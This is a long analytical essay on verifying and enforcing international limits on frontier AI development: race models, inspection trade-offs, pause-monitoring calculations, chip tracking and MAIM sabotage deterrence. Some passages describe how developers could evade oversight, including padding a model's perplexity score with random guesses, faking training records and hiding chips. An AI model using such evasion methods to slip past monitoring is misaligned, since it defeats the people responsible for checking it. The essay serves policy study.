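These differences make it hard to agree on one number for how capable a model is, but some developers want to try. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

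Suppose a model predicts four words in turn and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure is attractive because developers can calculate it for any model that predicts text, and it doesn't run out of difficult questions as a benchmark does.

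Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit based on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. This can make a model much better at the tasks without making it better at predicting text.

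A limit would also give developers, who usually want good scores, a reason to cheat to get bad ones, which is very easy. If the developer in the example mixed the model's predictions half and half with random guesses from a large vocabulary, each probability would fall by almost half and the perplexity would rise to nearly 8. The developer could remove the random guesses after the measurement and recover the original model.

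Kaplan works for a competitor, but his objection is sound, at least for governments that distrust the developer. Auditors with access to the model could catch a trick this crude, and a later section discusses whether a government should require such audits at home. A foreign government would have only the published number and the developer's word that the number came from its strongest model.

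## How verification changes the incentive to wait

Verification gives a distrustful government evidence about a rival's capabilities or conduct that it can check for itself. This should make waiting safer, because a government that can see what its rival is doing has less reason to act on its fears. But the evidence may alarm the government, and the rival may have good reasons to refuse access.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

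In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, competitors racing to build a dangerous technology could go faster by neglecting safety. Under some conditions, knowing more about each other led them to neglect it more. The model assumed that the best performer always won. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which luck also affects who wins.

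In the newer model, two states each start with a given research capability and choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety, and better performance improves its chance of winning. The winner then uses the technology. If it chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that ruins both states. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing.

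A race's decisiveness is how much a small lead matters. At a decisiveness of 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives it a 95% chance. When decisiveness is extremely high, a state with any lead wins.

Suppose any lead wins and enmity is 0.9. A state with a capability of 0.95 that cannot see its rival's capability chooses a safety level of 0.5, so it has a 50% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. Now suppose both states can see each other's capability. If the rival's capability is 0.9 lower, the leader can be completely safe. If it is only 0.09 lower, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

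Whether openness helps on average depends on decisiveness. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration, public knowledge of capabilities raises the risk of disaster when decisiveness is above about 6 and lowers it when decisiveness is below that. Lower decisiveness means luck matters more, so a state gains less by cutting corners, and states that can see each other's capabilities become careful again more quickly. The model also includes a case where states don't know their own capability, which is never riskier than each state knowing only its own. This case is of little use for policy because developers already know how capable their models are.

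The race is even more dangerous if the loser's system can also cause a disaster. Each state then bears the risk of its rival's carelessness no matter how careful it is, so it gains less by being careful. The loser's system seems likely to pose this danger in an AI race, since the loser would probably be running powerful systems too.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with several historical races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to convince the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The Americans could not check his claim. Their air force thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and they built their own as fast as they could. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to their 40.

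The case supports the claim that unverified boasts are dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that learning the truth calms rivals. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after learning that it was well ahead. The paper's example of close rivals racing in the open is the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, after which President Eisenhower sped up the American satellite programme. That fits the prediction about speed, though rushing a satellite posed little danger to others.

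The model suggests that a large and visible lead in AI would calm both sides, while a public ranking showing them nearly level could make them reckless. Tan's model had a similar result for monitoring late in a race. Inspectors could reduce this danger by reporting only whether each side had kept to an agreed limit, without revealing how close it was to the next breakthrough. The states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model can't use information in that way because they have no option of agreeing to stop racing.

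### Why inspections can endanger the side that admits them

Agreements to stop arming are rare, even though the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016 and rivals could save money by arming less. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that such agreements are difficult because inspectors would see more than whether a state is arming. They find the usual explanation, that each side expects the other to cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can usually prove that it isn't arming by letting inspectors in.

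Inspections under an agreement must be thorough enough to deter the host from cheating, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement.

Suppose the inspecting state values an agreement at 10 and could get 4 by attacking without inside knowledge. Inspections also show it where to strike, so if they detect a share *t* of all cheating, attacking is worth 4 + 10 × *t*. The inspected state is safe only while *t* is below 60%, the point at which attacking is worth as much as the agreement. The two states can therefore agree on a detection rate between 50% and 60% if 50% is enough to deter cheating, but they cannot agree if deterrence takes 70%. If inspections revealed half as much about where to strike, attacking would be worth only 9 even with perfect detection, and an agreement would be possible again.

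Coe and Vaynman prove that without this trade-off, the two sides can always make a deal. This holds even if one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly, because a deal would leave both no worse off militarily and save them the cost of arming. The result also changes how to read Debs and Monteiro's model, in which a target without a weapons programme can't prove that it has none. If the target can open itself to inspection, secret arming leads to war only when the inspecting side can't be trusted not to exploit what it learns.

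Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors partly because he wanted to keep Iran uncertain about Iraq's weapons. Coe and Vaynman stress another motive, his government's belief that the United States would use the most intrusive inspections to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany remained weaker, while Britain resisted them because they might expose its own military weaknesses. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could count without permission. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

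These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the trade-off is important. But officials who don't want an agreement can also use the fear of spies as an excuse, and it isn't always clear from the historical record whether their fear was real. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that a change of leadership or social unrest at home can also make an agreement between enemies possible, according to New Books Network's summary.

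AI looks like a difficult case. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons, because ships are large and don't resemble civilian products. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds that states don't want to give up a technology's valuable civilian uses to control its military ones. An inspector in a datacentre might learn how to sabotage it, or see training methods and customers' data. In the worst case, the inspector might help steal the model, which would shift the balance of power far more than an airbase inspection would.

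Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky for a country where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on most of what goes on. This may help somewhat in the United States, whose datacentres fit that description better than China's, but they fit it less well once the armed forces use the same buildings.

### What it takes to deter cheating

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much monitoring an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI would need, and how long they would be willing to pay for it. In the main example, survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over what happens afterwards is worth another 4. They share control equally unless one advances while the other waits, in which case the one that advances gets all of it.

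| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Value if there is none | Development or pause cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A country advances and its rival doesn't respond | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country waits while its rival advances | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing. It gets 3.2 rather than 2.5 if the other holds back, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if the other advances. So both race and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both held back. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made much the same argument in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, 2026). In Gan's game, he would be right unless the two countries could monitor each other cheaply enough.

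Monitoring may reveal that a country is advancing in secret. If its rival finds out in time, the rival restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because racing gives the rival 1.0 and waiting gives it only 0.6. A country that cheats undetected gets 0.7 more than it would from honest cooperation, but one caught in time gets 2.2 less than if it had gone undetected. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%.

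Monitoring therefore doesn't have to be close to perfect. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* uses similar reasoning about deterrence to argue that inspectors don't need to make every violation physically impossible, because states in an agreement would want to keep any cheating secret.

The time available to catch a cheat is the response window, the period between a rival's secret advance and the moment when answering it no longer helps. If monitoring produces on average *m* findings a month about a programme that is cheating, the chance of at least one finding in a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*m* × *w*). This reaches 32% when *m* × *w* = 0.383, so the monitoring needed is

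*m* = 0.383 / *w*

With a 12-month window, that is 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, a finding would take about 31 months on average, but the chance of an early one is enough that cheating isn't worth the risk.

The expected losses from cheating deter only a government that weighs them against the gains. One that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which in Gan's example would lower each country's payoff by 5.2, while cooperation gains each only 1.5 over racing. An agreement on these terms would therefore suit a government that trusts its rival to weigh the consequences, but would do little to reassure one that fears its rival is reckless.

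### Why the time to respond runs out

The 1.5 also limits how much monitoring the two countries will accept. In the example, each country loses 27 × *m* from monitoring, where *m* is the number of findings a month, so neither will agree to more than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.0556 findings a month. At that level, deterrence works only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

At the start of the pause, the window is comfortably longer than this. The follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. In Gan's calibration, 81% of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's ideas spreading to it. As the follower gets closer, it has less to copy and must do more of the research itself, so the last part of the gap takes longest to close.

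But both sides keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that each side's computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of that power. After two years of honest compliance, neither side's models have changed, but the follower has 16 times the computing power and could do its own research four times as fast. A secret programme that started then would catch the leader in 5.74 months instead of 12, and a government that watched only the gap between the two sides' models would miss this change.

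| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so at 24 months both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Their preference changes at month 18.9.

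If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a cheat to catch up. If it cost twice as much, the two countries would never agree. If a government needed two months to restart its programme after an alarm, the agreement would end at month 10.9 instead of 18.9.

Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out the danger Coe and Vaynman describe. If exposing its datacentres to foreign inspectors harmed a country as much as paying for the inspections, the effect would be the same as doubling the cost of inspections, and there would be no agreement. Technology that lets inspectors check a site without learning its secrets could therefore matter more than technology that only makes inspections cheaper.

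The two countries can also make cooperation worth more. Gan estimates that requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader might reduce the chance of catastrophe in the example from 10% to 6.8%. Cooperating would then be worth 2.6, so cheating would be less tempting and both sides would pay for more monitoring. The agreement would last until month 25.5.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

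An agreement is harder when the follower is strong. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind would need only 4.4 months to catch up, because it would do its own research rather than depend on the leader's ideas. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either side would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the two sides could at least begin an agreement.

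If the two sides are level, whichever cheats pulls ahead immediately, before any monitoring could catch it. Whether they can reach an agreement then depends on how large a decisive lead would have to be. Gan finds that the two would never agree if a gain equal to six months of full-speed progress were enough, but that they could cooperate until month 12.4 if it took 12 months' worth.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also found close rivals the most dangerous. In their model, knowing that a rival is close tempts a state to neglect safety, whereas in Gan's, a close rival leaves less time to respond. Both results suggest that the United States and China would find it easier to agree while one of them is clearly ahead, although a leader that feels safe may see less need for an agreement.

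### How far to trust the dates

The estimate of month 18.9 is too uncertain to plan around. Gan acknowledges having no evidence for the values that the two countries place on survival and control. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements from the AI Futures Project, not measurements. Gan also assumes the leader's own opportunity to cheat, and inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm.

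The results also depend on how dangerous AI is. The scenario behind the calibration implies an 80% chance of catastrophe if both sides race from the start of the pause, compared with 40% in the game. With the scenario's risks, the leader would at first rather let a cheater go ahead than race against it, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Cooperation would become possible only after 6.1 months, once safety research had made a race less dangerous, and would end at month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, each side would gain so little from an agreement that the agreement would end almost immediately.

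Gan also assumes that the leader loses once it is overtaken, which is questionable. In the calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the highest level of capability first. Cheating is decisive in this setting only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do something important, such as launch a cyberattack.

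The general argument is more convincing than the dates. It depends only on chips accumulating while the models stay the same, and it holds in every version Gan tries that has a window at all. An agreement could also delay the end of cooperation directly by limiting the supply of new chips. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would end sooner, at month 10.9, so slower growth should make it last longer.

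Some restraint doesn't need an agreement. In the calibration, the leader could stop alone for up to 12 months without losing its lead, and if it spent that time on safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 80% to 29%. A joint pause of the same length would lower it to 27%. These figures assume that the danger ends for everyone when the first country reaches the highest level. If the follower's programme carried on after that, the leader's pause would leave the chance of catastrophe at 94%.

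### Plan A and the chips that nobody can find

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is "Plan A", which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

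Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains how the two countries would check on each other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few factories can make them. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move nearly all of them to datacentres that each side's auditors could inspect. The planners estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips this way.

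A five-year pause could be feasible even though it is much longer than Gan's 18.9 months, because Gan's model assumes that a country that cheats advances its whole programme in secret. Under Plan A, it could secretly use only the 1.5% of its chips that nobody had found. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, the hidden project would advance at about 12% of full speed. Work that took the whole programme 18 months would take the hidden project about 12 years if neither gained more chips. This is close to the planners' estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

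A country could also expel the auditors and use all its chips openly. Its rival would know at once, but whichever side could restart faster would have an advantage. A hidden project would go faster if it could borrow ideas from permitted research, much of which Plan A would make public.

The plan's supporters don't expect it to last indefinitely either. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026 after Russia's war in Ukraine had already led to its suspension. Chips and training methods also improve every year. Once someone can train a dangerous system on hardware a university might own, counting the chips in giant datacentres no longer helps. Critics of the plan worry that a much more efficient training method could suddenly make this possible, and neither auditors nor chip records would give any warning of such a discovery.

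### What inspectors could check

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls it one of the most promising things to check, because developers of frontier AI need it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the number of calculations in a training run and track AI chips to enforce the cap.

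According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors need to confirm both that the computing a developer declares follows the rules and that the developer doesn't have a large amount it hasn't declared. Some of the main checks are much harder than others.

| What to check | How inspectors could do it | How ready the method is |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at declared datacentres | Visit and count them | Ready, if the host grants access |
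| Records of a training run | Re-run samples and compare the results | Needs more research |
| Unexplained computing at a known site | Compare power use and network traffic with the declared work | Needs more research |
| Hidden datacentres | Chip sales records, intelligence, interviews, whistleblowers | Partly ready, with uncertain results |

Counting chips is the simplest form of verification. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), physical inspections could begin immediately, while chips that report their own location would need new technology.

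Training records would help inspectors check what the chips are doing. The developer would record its code, its data and the versions of the model it saved during training. Inspectors would pick entries at random and rerun them on computers they trusted to see whether they got the same result. If they reran one entry in every thousand, a developer that disguised a forbidden training run as 383 false entries would have a 32% chance of getting caught, the level that deters cheating in Gan's example. With 3,000 false entries, the chance would be 95%. These figures assume that every false entry fails when inspectors rerun it, but Baker and colleagues list fake data and code designed to pass such checks among the unsolved problems.

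Electricity meters could reveal work that a developer left out of its records. If the declared work should take 80 megawatts and the site draws 100, inspectors would want to know what the other 20 are for. There might be an innocent explanation, such as inefficient software. The developer might also have exaggerated how much power the declared work needs, which could hide undeclared work.

Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent methods: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence. If two independent methods each had a 20% chance of exposing a secret programme in time, together they would have a 36% chance, which is enough to deter cheating in Gan's example, though 20% is not. The combined chance would be lower if the same precautions could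 defeat both methods. For example, a government might defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews by putting its secret programme on a secure military base with staff it trusted completely.

Governments could soon start using the verification methods that rely on people. Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to be easy to evade until engineers have built them and tested them against attacks, and Plan A's supporters think the technology for monitoring datacentres would take one or two years. If forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, a government that delays this technical work until it has decided to seek an agreement will probably be too late.

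Preparing for verification is therefore one of the better uses of waiting, and it commits a government to very little. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP wants American officials to use their talks with China to prepare verification measures. More basically, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that neither country has given any agency clear authority to evaluate frontier AI. The two governments can hardly agree on what inspectors should do until each decides which agency would send them.

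Governments don't have to start by verifying everything. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that strict control of even one part of the chain from chip factories to finished AI services can be useful. Chip production looks like the best place to start, because there are few factories and inspecting them wouldn't expose anyone's models.

### Secret projects and intentions

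Inspectors can confirm what is in a building, but they can't search every building in a country. They can still estimate the maximum size of a secret project. Suppose records show that a country has received 10 million advanced chips and inspectors have found 98.5% of them. The other 150,000 may be broken, resold or in use at a hidden site. A rival can't tell which, but it knows that no secret project is using a million chips, provided that the records are complete. Smuggling makes it doubtful that records for China are complete, and a government could falsify the records of factories it controls.

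The limit also weakens as methods improve. If they improve threefold each year, as supposed earlier, the missing 150,000 chips could do as much two years from now as 1.35 million can do today. A share of missing chips that is acceptable at the start of an agreement may be too large by the end, so inspectors would have to keep searching even if nobody cheated.

Intentions are even harder to verify. Baker and colleagues caution that confirming a developer followed a technical rule, such as a cap on the size of training runs, doesn't prove that the rule addressed the danger. Training records also wouldn't show whether a navy planned to use the model.

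Good monitoring makes intentions matter less while an agreement lasts. Coe and Vaynman point out that if one side would detect and answer any cheating immediately, it doesn't need to know whether the other is hostile. That protection ends with the agreement. A hostile government might keep every rule for two years, gain computing power equivalent to 16 times as many chips, and then leave. Until it left, its inspection reports would look the same as those of a government that meant to stay.

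## Threatening to disable a rival's AI project instead of waiting

Inspections and agreed limits need the rival's consent. A government that cannot get it could instead threaten to disable the rival's most dangerous AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a strategy based on this threat. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect that if one state tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence alone, its rivals will sabotage the attempt. Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

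Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles nuclear deterrence fairly loosely, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to act before the rival finishes its project. In their September 2025 answer to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope it will work for some years, until states can move to verifiable arrangements.

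Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) distinguishes two claims that critics often conflate: that states will threaten to disable rivals' AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, and that governments should encourage such threats because they are the safest path available. A government could accept the first claim and reject the second. Even the first claim holds only if the trailing state sees the danger, detects the project in time, can disable it and dares to do so, and the leader then gives way.

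### Seeing the danger

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than other states could counter them, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. They add that the leading state might lose control of its system, which would threaten its allies as well as its enemies. Even a state that fully trusted the leader's intentions would therefore have a reason to object.

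Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike apply here, but whether China would believe in the danger is a separate question. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. China has capable spies, and American laboratories are poorly protected. But influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Spies are also better at finding out what a laboratory has built than at predicting how that technology will affect the balance of power.

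Delaney wrote this after the September reply, which answers an earlier critique by him and Peter Wildeford. The two had questioned whether governments would have the foresight to act, and had noted that the two countries were probably only months apart in AI. In the reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence services routinely watch rival technology and that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert as American ones. They also expect automated research to widen the narrow gap quickly.

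That argument works for analysts, but somebody still has to persuade a head of government. Leaders' ignorance of AI is now less of an obstacle, since Trump and Xi have discussed it at their summits. But a leader can worry about AI accidents without expecting a rival to dominate their country.

### Detecting the project in time

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), considers detection the plan's critical weakness. Spies can count chips and datacentres, but a better algorithm may matter more and is much harder to see. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with far less infrastructure than American developers used. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for intelligence services to follow. Spying also creates a danger, because a spy who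 can judge how far a project has advanced may be able to steal from it.

Threatening to disable a rival's AI project is harder when the rival has many developers, because a larger share of alarms will be false. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models. If exactly one of twelve had begun a dangerous project, Chinese intelligence would flag it 80% of the time, but would also wrongly flag each of the other eleven 10% of the time. On average it would raise 0.8 correct alarms and 1.1 false ones, so 58% of its alarms would be false. With only three laboratories to watch, the figure would be 20%.

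Arnold also expects pressure to strike first. If each side thinks the other will attack once it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack first, and each knows the other does too.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but attribute this to the race for superintelligence rather than to MAIM. The doubts would indeed exist without MAIM, but a standing threat of sabotage makes a false alarm more dangerous, for the reasons set out in Debs and Monteiro's model of mistaken attacks. Officials who might otherwise argue for months about a suspicious datacentre would already have plans and a public threat to live up to.

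### Drawing a red line

Deterrence usually involves a red line, an act that the other side knows will bring a response. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human help. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the plan against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that its most serious fault is the lack of a workable red line.

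Automated research comes so late that a follower might have no second chance if it notices the start a few weeks late. A leader could also approach automated research in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A developer that only wants a model to write better software may also make it better at AI research, by an amount the developer can't predict.

MIRI also argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections a state can't see the conduct it is threatening to punish, so the threat isn't credible. The state would have to threaten something else the rival values, and the rival would reasonably regard that as blackmail.

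Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also think automated research would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. If the research moved faster, inspections could support earlier red lines with wider margins.

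The comparison with cyberattacks is of limited help. Everyone would notice a blackout across the United States, even if they disagreed about the right response, but the automation of AI research has no such obvious moment. METR had to work inside Anthropic to establish that progress there had sped up, so a foreign government would have struggled to identify the month when the company came too close to automating AI research.

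MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in datacentres, which outsiders could monitor more easily. But this would delay many of AI's benefits, and both countries have already built much of what it would forbid.

### Disabling the project

The case that today's AI projects are vulnerable is fairly strong. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings that are difficult to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to protect everything would fall behind its competitors. Rivals' options range from covert cyberattacks to open force, and MAIM's supporters want states to start with the milder ones so that the leading developer has a chance to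 back down.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would achieve more than delay. A developer whose model has been damaged can restore an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued more slowly.

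A follower gains much less from delaying the leader if the leader strikes back. Suppose the leader is 12 months from a decisive capability and the follower is 18 months away. If sabotage cuts the leader's speed by 30%, the leader needs about 17 months, and its advantage shrinks from six months to less than one. If the leader then does the same to the follower, the follower needs about 26 months, and the gap grows to more than eight. The leader's five-month delay could still be useful if both sides used the time to negotiate or make their systems safer.

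### Daring to attack

The follower has to risk war with a nuclear power to carry out its threat. Delaney gives a 60% chance that China would act forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months if it expected to be dominated otherwise. He finds the strategic logic strong, but thinks Chinese leaders and institutions would find it hard to start such action. They might also prefer to copy or steal American models.

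Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also object that threatening sabotage is unilateral and coercive, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is self-defence against an aggressive bid for total dominance. That follows only if the leader is making such a bid. A company that automates its research to sell better products may have no such aim, and its rivals can't easily tell whether it does.

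Norms have shifted somewhat since that exchange. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In August, Stokes wrote in a report for CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, that the United States should consider military strikes on Chinese datacentres if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first. But a proposal to consider strikes is much weaker evidence of changing norms than a strike would be, and Iran did not attack the territory of a nuclear-armed rival.

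### Making the leader give way

Rehman and colleagues question whether even a believable threat would stop the leader. The leader would lose its programme whether it halted the work or was sabotaged, so it would have little more to lose by continuing.

Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to the leader, and an attempt costs 10 whether or not it succeeds. The threat of sabotage would deter the leader only if sabotage had more than a 90% chance of stopping the attempt. If the follower would also do 50 units of other damage in response to any attempt, a chance of more than 40% would be enough.

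Deterrence by denial is a threat to make an attempt fail, and deterrence by punishment is a threat to inflict further damage. MIRI expects denial to be too weak when the prize is so large. MAIM would then have to rely on punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which is considerably more likely to end in general war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the leader continues its project, because the leader has to spend resources on protection and may choose less risky methods. They add that if it ignores repeated warnings and hardens its sites, its rivals will have ample confirmation that its intentions are belligerent.

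The last claim is the least convincing, because a peaceful developer would also harden its datacentres after somebody attacked them. If 95% of hostile developers and 80% of peaceful ones would do so, hardening would raise a 40% estimate that the developer is hostile to only 44%. Gradual escalation also depends on each side understanding the other's moves. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American players meant their actions to show restraint, but the Chinese players took them for preparations to fight.

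Delaney puts the chance that the United States would back down at 60%. Multiplying his three estimates (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about a 25% chance that threats and sabotage would delay superintelligence by six months or more. These are one researcher's judgements, and raising each by ten percentage points would bring the result to 39%. Most of the disagreement about MAIM is about what would happen next. Delaney thinks MAIM's stability would depend heavily on verification, since without it each side would be tempted to break out in secret.

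Hendrycks and Khoja agree that verification matters, and they think the threat of sabotage would pressure reluctant states to accept it. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests the opposite, because a state whose rival openly prepares to sabotage its datacentres has an unusually good reason to keep inspectors out.

### What leaders believe about AI

Burdette and Demelash ask more broadly when any state would use force over AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their four main variables: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Each could be high or low in the case of AI.

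| Variable | Attack is more tempting if | Attack is less tempting if |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | AI improves itself and quickly changes the military balance | AI spreads slowly, leaving time to catch up |
| Effectiveness of attack | Progress depends on a few vulnerable datacentres | Developers have dispersed, hardened or duplicated them |
| Cost of attack | The conflict would stay limited | It could become a general war |
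| Inevitability of conflict | Leaders expect a stronger rival to attack or make extreme demands | They expect to be able to live with a stronger rival |

In late 2026 the third row is probably the strongest restraint on the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons. The second row favours attack more now than it may in a few years, because much of the world's AI computing is still at a few very large sites. The first row is in dispute. AI research is accelerating, but armed forces still need time to turn its results into weapons.

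*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of Burdette and Demelash's study, works through three scenarios and finds that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. MAIM is mainly about followers sabotaging a leader, whereas this finding suggests a danger that the leader will attack its followers. The finding is plausible because a state that already had AGI could use it to attack more effectively and would know from experience what its rival was about to gain.

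According to the passages that Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. They would also have to believe that force could prevent this without starting a general war. If a leader had to accept four such propositions, and had an independent 50% chance of accepting each, the chance of accepting all four would be about 6%. At 80% each, it would be about 41%. In reality, a leader who held one of these beliefs would tend to hold the others, so the risk could change quickly if one event made several of them more credible.

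Clark sees a dilemma in whether to explain powerful AI to policymakers at all. Keeping them ignorant seems a poor solution because they would learn about it in a crisis. But the dilemma is especially awkward for MAIM because it deters only if leaders believe that superintelligence would be decisive, and that belief also makes them more willing to attack. Delaney writes that a supporter of MAIM might favour policies such as making China more worried about a race to superintelligence. This would strengthen the deterrent but also raise the risk of war.

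Exercises with human players give some support to the point about beliefs. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of them in which participants respond to an AI crisis under a simulated national security adviser. Players who thought moving first gave an advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

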